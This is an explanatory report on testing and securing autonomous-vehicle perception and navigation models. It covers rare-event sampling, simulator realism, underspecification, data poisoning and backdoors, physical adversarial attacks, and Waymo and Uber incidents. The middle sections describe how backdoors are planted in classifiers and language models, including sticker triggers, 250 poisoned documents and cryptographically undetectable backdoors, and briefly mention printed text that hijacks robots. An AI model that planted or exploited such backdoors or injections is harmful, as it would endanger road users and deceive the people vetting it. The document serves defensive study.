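Their example has failures at both ends of a bell curve. Suppose the car also crashes when it underestimates the distance by 3.5 standard deviations or more, because it brakes sharply for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it. The probability of this is 2.3 in 10,000, which brings the true total to 2.6 in 10,000. But the shifted curve, centred on large overestimates, produces such an underestimate only once in about 31 trillion runs. The testers will almost certainly never see one, so they will report 3.2 in 100,000, less than an eighth of the true figure, with an apparent margin of error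 of 10%.

The formula is still correct on average over endless repetitions, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one experiment. The average is correct because if one of those underestimates did turn up, it would count as several billion crashes and make up for all the experiments that missed it.

In this example, the remedy is to draw half of the runs from around each group of failures. Arief and colleagues prove that such a mixture is efficient if it includes the most likely point of every group, but testers of a black box don't know how many groups there are. Their method trains a classifier to outline the failures and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which roughly means that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a success. Pedestrians violate this assumption, because someone who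 runs a little faster may get across before the car arrives. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds that some older methods can underestimate the risk even when the assumption holds.

### Learning where to sample

Testers usually have to find a good proposal during testing. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the worst runs so far. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reports that this method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling in driving simulations.

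Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a different method to test a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They described each landing approach with only two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator drew the image. A surrogate, a statistical model much quicker to run than the simulator, predicted where the network would miss the runway and how uncertain each prediction was. Each round tested one landing approach where the surrogate was very uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favoured landing approaches that were likely in real flights.

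After 333 rounds, or 999 simulations, the method had found 571 failures, while random sampling would have found about six. The surrogate estimated the overall probability of a miss at 0.58%, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 simulations. Random sampling would need about 17,000 for a 10% error. Moss and colleagues had no true value to check this estimate against, but in simpler test problems where they did, the errors were below 1%. In another test, with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, searching just the boundary gave an average error of 94%, compared with 4% when they used all three kinds of point.

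Two numbers can't describe weather, time of day or different airports. Even a driving scene reduced to basic facts about each car has many more possible states. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, allowed each car only 900 combinations of position, speed, lane and turn signal, but five cars together have about 590 trillion. They made the problem manageable by analysing the tested car with one other car at a time, then training a network to combine the results.

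Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, deal with long sequences by choosing each disturbance according to the current state. For a pendulum that a controller is trying to balance, their proposal learned to push it further in whichever direction it was already leaning. They compared methods on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The table gives the average size of the error, as a share of the failure probability:

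| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain sampling would need between 1.5 and 5 million runs to reach a 10% error on these systems. The reference values came from 10 million plain runs per system. The pendulum failed in only about 200 of its runs, so its reference value is itself uncertain by about 7%.

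On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method failed in the way Arief and colleagues warned about. It pushed in only one direction, missed the falls on the other side, and underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. The estimates varied by only about five percentage points between trials, so repeating the experiment would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

Newer generative methods can describe more complicated sets of failures, but they can still miss some. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes training one model on collisions at a four-way intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were so much more frequent that the model missed those from other directions, and the researchers had to train a separate model for each scenario. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026)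 combines several generative models and pushes them apart so that they don't all converge on the same failures. This method gave accurate estimates on a set of difficult test problems without prior knowledge of where the failures were. Those results are good evidence for the method, but they can't guarantee that the combined models will find every failure in the next system.

### When a search finds nothing

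Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They point out that those encounters may not have contained one, or the search may have missed it.

A random test that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the truck completes 2,000 random runs without a crash, the rule of three puts its crash rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, for that scenario and noise model. A search of 2,000 runs that finds no crash gives no such bound, because the runs are not a random sample. Even so, an engineer may reasonably have more confidence in a system after a search finds no failures in it, if the same search method has found many in similar systems.

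A search that finds no failures can prove safety only with an assumption about what happens between the tested points. For example, suppose engineers know that changing a sensor error by one metre never changes the miss distance by more than three metres. If the car misses by at least four metres in tests spaced one metre apart, it cannot crash at any error between them. Engineers rarely know such a limit for a large neural network. The number of tests also multiplies with each additional disturbance. A hidden trigger planted during training may produce no near misses to guide the search.

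### The gap between simulator and world

These failure probabilities are for the simulator, and they apply to the real world only if the disturbance model is right. Estimates for very rare failures are very sensitive to errors in that model. In the example with an error of six standard deviations, if the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the testers assumed, the failure probability is about 25 times higher. Importance sampling can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability in 700 runs, but justifying that estimate would still require measurements of extreme errors.

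Cameras are especially hard to simulate. Lee and colleagues gave their aircraft perfect sensors, and Warner and colleagues added errors directly to the other vehicle's position, so neither study tested whether a model can recognise what it sees. Moss and colleagues used images, but from a flight simulator. They suggest flying some of the safer simulated approaches for real and comparing the results.

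A perception model can also give the same answer for a real image and its simulated copy but rely on different features in each. It might detect a car from its outline in one and its shadow in the other, and then fail when the shadow disappears. *C-DFF* (2026) looks for such differences by comparing which parts of a scene, such as cars or road, determine the model's output in matched pairs of real and synthetic driving images. It found such differences, which engineers can use to decide where to improve a simulator.

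Some developers now use learned world models, which generate video of what would happen after each action instead of calculating it from hand-written physics. Their video can look more realistic than that of older simulators, but they are also trained models that nobody has fully verified. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Vista and Epona, on 400 driving clips. Vista produced slightly more realistic video on the standard measure, but its generated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing. On average, Vista kept the car within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2 seconds, or about 44 metres at 50 km/h.

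Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training data, which mostly show what human drivers chose to do. A planner that steers towards the kerb or brakes for no reason creates situations that are rare in those data. A search for failures favours such situations, so it is likely to test the planner where the simulator is least reliable. It may then report crashes that could not happen on a real road and miss others that could. Oefinger and colleagues would accept a world model's results as safety evidence only after developers have shown, within stated conditions, that success in the simulation predicts success in reality. Showing this requires real driving, though perhaps much less than measuring the failure rate directly would.

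## What can go wrong during training that later tests miss?

A test reveals a fault only if it includes an input that triggers the fault. Engineers usually take their test data from the same source as their training data, so a gap or mistake in that source affects both, and the model still scores well. Someone who tampers with the training can hide a fault far better. In the extreme case, finding it by testing would require breaking modern cryptography.

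### Faults that nobody planted

Suppose that one pedestrian in 5,000 in a collection of street images uses a wheelchair. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians from that collection then contains about two wheelchair users, and missing both lowers a detector's test score by only 0.02 percentage points. Testers could not tell from that score that the detector would miss many more pedestrians near a hospital, where wheelchairs are much more common.

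In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) review each stage of model development for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They warn of unrepresentative data and of wrong labels, which can make up as much as 30% of an existing dataset. Random mistakes in the test labels lower the score, which gives engineers a reason to investigate, but consistent mistakes are harder to notice. If the people labelling the images habitually overlook pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, a detector that also overlooks them will score higher than one that finds them.

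Test data also have to be independent of the training data. If engineers shuffled all the frames from a car's camera and set some aside for testing, almost every test frame would have a near copy in the training set, because successive frames look alike. A model could then score well from memory. The nuScenes driving dataset avoids this by keeping all the frames from a scene in the same set. It has 1,000 scenes filmed by six cameras, and according to *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the official split assigns 700 of them to training, 150 to validation and 150 to testing. Testing on such a split still doesn't measure how well the model would work with a different make of camera.

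A model can also be right for the wrong reason. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network may learn to look for the grass. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such shortcuts "natural trojans", because an attacker can exploit them in the same way as a fault planted on purpose. The report covers a research programme on hidden faults in AI models, launched in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The network would pass a test on images from the same clinics, because those images would have the same ink on them.

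Driving models have this weakness too. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, report an experiment on detectors that combine several camera views into an overhead map of the traffic. The experimenters left the target vehicles untouched and placed specially designed objects elsewhere in the scene. Several detectors consistently performed worse, which showed they relied too much on a vehicle's surroundings. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because its vehicles appear in their usual surroundings.

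### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ink on a skin lesion misleads every network trained on those pictures, because using the ink improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem they call underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, determine which of these models the engineers get.

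A simple epidemic model gives an exact example. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

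To find out whether neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures. The copies differed only in the seed for the random numbers used in training. The team then tested them on ordinary pictures, on digitally degraded versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

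| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The fall in average accuracy shows that all the networks performed poorly on unfamiliar images. The last column shows underspecification, because the networks' scores were nearly the same on ordinary images but varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on degraded ones, so choosing the best performer on the usual test would not have helped. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

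A larger classifier, trained on far more pictures, was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy also varied more on degraded images than on ordinary ones. Ten copies of a medical network that detects diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern, performing alike on images from the types of camera used in training but differently on images from a type not used in training. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem.

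D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for every property the application needs, such as tolerance of blur. These stress tests can pick out the better candidates, but even a network two standard deviations above average would be right on only about a quarter of pixelated images. The tests also cover only the conditions that somebody thought of.

### Who could tamper with a model

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also make a model worse in general, for instance by switching labels. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these aims by their effect on clean data, meaning data without a trigger. General damage lowers the model's accuracy on clean data, so an ordinary test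 can catch it, whereas a backdoored model stays accurate.

Damaging a model's general performance also takes more bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the text they used to train language models. The models' quality on clean text fell roughly as a fixed power of that share, so a tiny share did little harm.

Several parties could tamper with a model during training. Anyone who publishes on the web or sells datasets may end up supplying training data, and contractors who label images or write example answers can introduce poisoned examples. A firm hired to train the model controls everything about it, including the final weights. The maker of a pretrained model, which others download and adapt, has the same control over the starting point. Berghoff and colleagues add that the software frameworks used for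 training may contain bugs or backdoors. According to Virginia Tech's *Cyber Sentinel* project, many separate suppliers develop the software and hardware in autonomous vehicles. It is impractical, according to the report on TrojAI, for any single organisation to vet all its outside data and models fully.

### Stickers, documents and driving models

The best-known early demonstration of a backdoor is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It describes a traffic-sign classifier that recognised American signs normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor reduced accuracy on images without the sticker by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested the classifier on their own pictures would have accepted it. When Gu and colleagues retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy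 by 25% on average.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless and easy to measure.

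The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. They found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share during fine-tuning, a later stage of training for which developers often rely on contractors for data.

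*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that attacks on language models succeeded more often as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any tested. The planted behaviour was always a fixed piece of text, so the experiments do not show whether an attacker could as durably plant behaviour that adapts to circumstances.

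The figure of 250 may not apply to a pedestrian detector, which learns from labelled pictures that its maker may have collected with its own cars. But some newer driving models are built on a pretrained language model and answer questions about a scene in words. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* studies two versions of one such model, DriveVLM, with 235 and 769 million parameters. Both use T5, a language model that Google trained on web text. The study uses graffiti and cross-lingual text as triggers, and its data are questions about nuScenes scenes. It measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's answer, how often clean inputs produce that answer by mistake, and how good the other answers remain. A developer who receives a backdoored model knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's answer, and so can measure only the quality of the ordinary answers.

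A backdoor, which makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular trigger, may hardly change the model's overall accuracy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports tests of ResNet18, a common image classifier. In one test, a version without the backdoor mistook one type of blood cell for another in 19% of pictures containing the trigger, and a backdoored version did so in 96%. Both were 98% accurate overall. In a test with ships and trucks, the backdoor raised the error rate on pictures containing the trigger from 33% to 93%, but lowered overall accuracy only from 94% to 91%. A customer who had no version without the backdoor for comparison would probably not find 91% suspicious.

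### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a way to produce a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell from a normally trained one by sending inputs and reading outputs. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The existence of such functions is an assumption, but digital signatures and the rest of modern cryptography depend on it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

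Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it and keep a secret key. With the key, that person can change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, a tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so the two have practically the same accuracy. Anyone can look for adversarial examples in a model without a backdoor, but only someone with the key can use this backdoor. Seeing a few altered inputs does not help anyone else produce new ones.

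Suppose that one input in 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, triggers the fault. A machine that had run a billion random tests every second since the Big Bang would have only about one chance in a trillion of having found it. A guided search would do no better, because an input that almost matches the trigger produces the same output as one that doesn't match at all.

If a model passes a billion tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in a billion with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs that arise by chance, not to an attacker's deliberate use of the one input that makes the model fail.

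The theorem is less alarming for a street camera than for a system that receives digital data. Lenses, weather and electronic noise change every picture, so an attacker could hardly control its exact pixel values, whereas a number in an electronic message arrives exactly as sent. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a modified backdoor could tolerate some noise.

For some networks, even a full inspection of the weights does not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two types of network with a single hidden layer, under more specific cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result for a class of deep networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. In both cases, the trainer could follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the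 random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' single-layer result also limits formal verification. These backdoored networks are not locally robust, so a sound verifier can never prove that they are. If the verifier could quickly prove robustness for honestly trained networks of the same type, its answers would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore nearly always fail to prove robustness in a reasonable time for networks of this type, even honestly trained ones.

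### Finding and removing backdoors

An attacker who can only corrupt the labels of training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reasons that planting a backdoor this way means teaching the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the trigger were too hard to learn, the attacker's training would also have failed. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

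The result means that a dishonest labelling contractor cannot plant an unbreakable backdoor through labels alone, but a firm that sets the weights or chooses the random numbers may be able to. It is of limited use before the first attack, because the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger. Kaneko expects these examples to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an incident.

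The TrojAI teams tried to detect backdoors without such examples. Some looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, which was fast and worked best on small models when the team had clean models for comparison. Others worked backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger, which took much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Detectors built for images often failed on language. Teams could weaken a backdoor once they found it, but could not be sure of removing it completely without harming the model.

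Users may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program P that is supposed to add and subtract numbers on a clock face of n hours but gets a random 15% of all sums wrong. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers, the most common result is correct about 99% of the time. This works even if an attacker chose x and y so that P gets their sum wrong, because the user never asks P to add x and y directly.

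The paper proves that similar methods work on trained models using only queries, whatever the trainer has done to them, if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This doesn't cover pedestrian detectors, because nobody knows how to work out whether one street image contains a pedestrian from the answers for other, random images. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, does apply to images and can neutralise a backdoor that needs only very small changes to the input. But the noisy copies all lie close to the attacker's image, and a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood.

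### Controlling data and training

Prevention starts with provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has handled it. Berghoff and colleagues recommend using cryptography to protect data in transit, checking the reliability of the people who label it, and inspecting random samples of labels from outside sources. These measures prevent later tampering but cannot show that the data were sound when a trusted supplier delivered them.

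Random inspection is also unlikely to catch a few hundred poisoned documents. If every document in the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters can check every document, but they have to be able to recognise the poisoned ones. A company that records its own driving data and labels it under supervision is much less exposed to poisoning than one that gathers text from the web.

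A customer who trains a new model from scratch, with its own random numbers, no longer has to trust whoever supplied the weights. It still needs clean data, because the new model can acquire a backdoor from the data. Training the supplied model a little further takes less computation but is much less reliable. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors only slowly, and the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier survived further training on another country's signs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can even deliver a network that ordinary further training does not change at all.

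A customer without enough computing power could ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also works only if the customer already knows how to train the model and is paying just for the computing power.

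Because of underspecification, retraining produces a different model even with the same data and program. The new model may match the old one on the usual test and still be worse on blurred or pixelated images, so engineers have to repeat the stress tests. They also can't easily expose a backdoor by looking for inputs on which the two models disagree, because models disagree even without one. D'Amour and colleagues' networks had no planted faults and disagreed on about one ordinary picture in six.

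## What can go wrong after a navigation model is deployed?

Once a vehicle enters service, its operating conditions start to diverge from its test conditions. Road crews close lanes, lenses get dirty, people interfere with signs and sensors, and the operator replaces the software. Drivers and pedestrians also learn how the vehicle behaves and adjust to it. Any of these changes can make a test result out of date, even if the test was sound.

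### Floods and closed lanes

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives after deployment. The input may be of a new kind, such as a flooded road, or the mix of familiar inputs may change, as when a delivery service moves from the suburbs to a city centre. In either case the model still produces an output, usually without a warning unless engineers have added a separate detector for unfamiliar input.

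An autonomous vehicle can recognise an unusual condition and still fail to respond safely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's account to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where and when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May the company was still developing a permanent fix.

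*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tested on California freeways for years before it began carrying the public on them in November 2025. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo concluded that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

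Waymo restricted freeway driving and sent out new software in June. The software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. These may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets.

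Cars that run the same model share its faults, so a confusing road layout can cause the same error in every car that reaches it. Seven cars entering closed lanes on one day are therefore not seven independent failures. The rule of three requires independent trials, and miles driven by the same fleet are not fully independent. These incidents also happened in a fleet that has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which shows that a fleet can have a good average record even if its software repeatedly gets a particular situation wrong.

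### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

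The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. From then on, its software kept changing the label it gave her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
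| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software no longer used the earlier positions that showed she was moving.

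At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. When the software predicted a collision, at 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software was supposed to use that second to check the hazard while the human operator took over. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

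Testing each component's accuracy would not have revealed this fault. The radar detected the woman in time, the software tracked an object in her position until the crash, and the system reported no sensor failures. In this encounter, the car would have passed a test of how early it detects obstacles.

A test of the labels would have found errors, but not the reason they were dangerous, which was that Uber's software lost its record of the pedestrian's movement whenever her label changed. Suppose one classifier calls her a bicycle in all of 50 frames, while another alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". The first is never right and the second is right half the time. But the software would have kept a continuous record of her movement with the first classifier and lost it 49 times with the second, so the first would probably have been safer despite being less accurate.

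After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which did not require a better classifier. Uber also let the car brake as hard as its limits permitted, even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, but that mileage did not make up for the lack of a requirement to handle such pedestrians.

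The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

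### Dirty and ageing sensors

Uber had recalibrated the test car's sensors five days before the crash. Regular calibration matters because a small shift in a sensor causes large position errors at a distance. If a camera turns by one degree in its mount, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side of its real position. A pedestrian on the kerb might then seem to be in the road, or the reverse.

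A dirty or scratched lens is harder to notice than a sensor that stops working, because the camera still delivers pictures. Those pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues found that a network that does well on sharp pictures can do very badly on blurred ones.

Different kinds of sensor can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cameras work poorly in the dark, but lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light. Radar works well in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture. Engineers can also compare the sensors' readings to catch slow changes. If the camera and the lidar start to give different positions for the same lamp posts, one of them has probably moved. This works less well when the same cause affects both sensors, such as wet snow covering the whole housing.

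### Stickers, posters and lasers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. On the road, an attacker cannot set individual pixels in the camera image and has to alter a physical object instead, so the alteration must work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

Attackers usually start with a publicly available detector. They use the same calculus that is used to train networks, but they adjust the colours of a patch instead of the network's weights. A program averages the patch's effect over many simulated views, changes the patch slightly and repeats. The printed sticker or poster may also fool other detectors, because models with similar training often have similar weaknesses. A hiding attack stops the model from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there.

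Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker can fire pulses at the sensor that look like reflections from an object that isn't there. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a related attack on the software that works out a car's position from lidar readings. In the paper's real-world experiments, the attack caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular algorithms.

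A simpler attack uses printed words as instructions to models that can read. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a test in which this attack worked on a small robotic car in a university building, under several kinds of lighting.

An attacker may have to deceive more than one sensor at once to fool a car that has cameras, lidar and radar. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted a single type of sensor. They note that attackers can also target the software that combines the readings. Their own attack used an infrared laser and false lidar points to create phantom objects, but they tested it only in simulation.

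### From the laboratory to complete cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later tests on a wider range of cars suggest that such attacks usually fail.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. The attacks used stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers designed the stickers on public AI models, without access to the cars' software. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack built on one AI model was tried on another. On the cars, the attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car (6.67%). However, one attack worked every time against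 a particular function of one car.

Wang and colleagues think the main reason may be that once the software in these cars detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. A hiding attack then has to work every time the software could detect the sign. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of detection attempts, and the software makes 20 independent attempts, the attack succeeds only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. An appearing attack has to work only once, so a fake sign that is detected as real in only 10% of attempts would succeed 88% of the time over the same 20 attempts.

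When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's weights. Laboratory scores can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of hiding attacks and understate the danger of appearing attacks, although the team did not test appearing attacks on the cars.

Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which included tracking, planning and control. Attackers can design around those other parts, though. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks against a complete system, then used the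 results to design one that takes the rest of the car into account. The low success rates on commercial cars are good evidence about existing attacks but weaker evidence about attacks designed for those cars.

### How an update can break what worked

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the new predictions, since the features existed before the update without causing this behaviour.

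The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October.

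Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, so in November 2026 the regulator opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the fix had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At least one later incident involved a mistake by a remote human assistant, so the number of incidents alone is not enough to determine whether the original fault remained.

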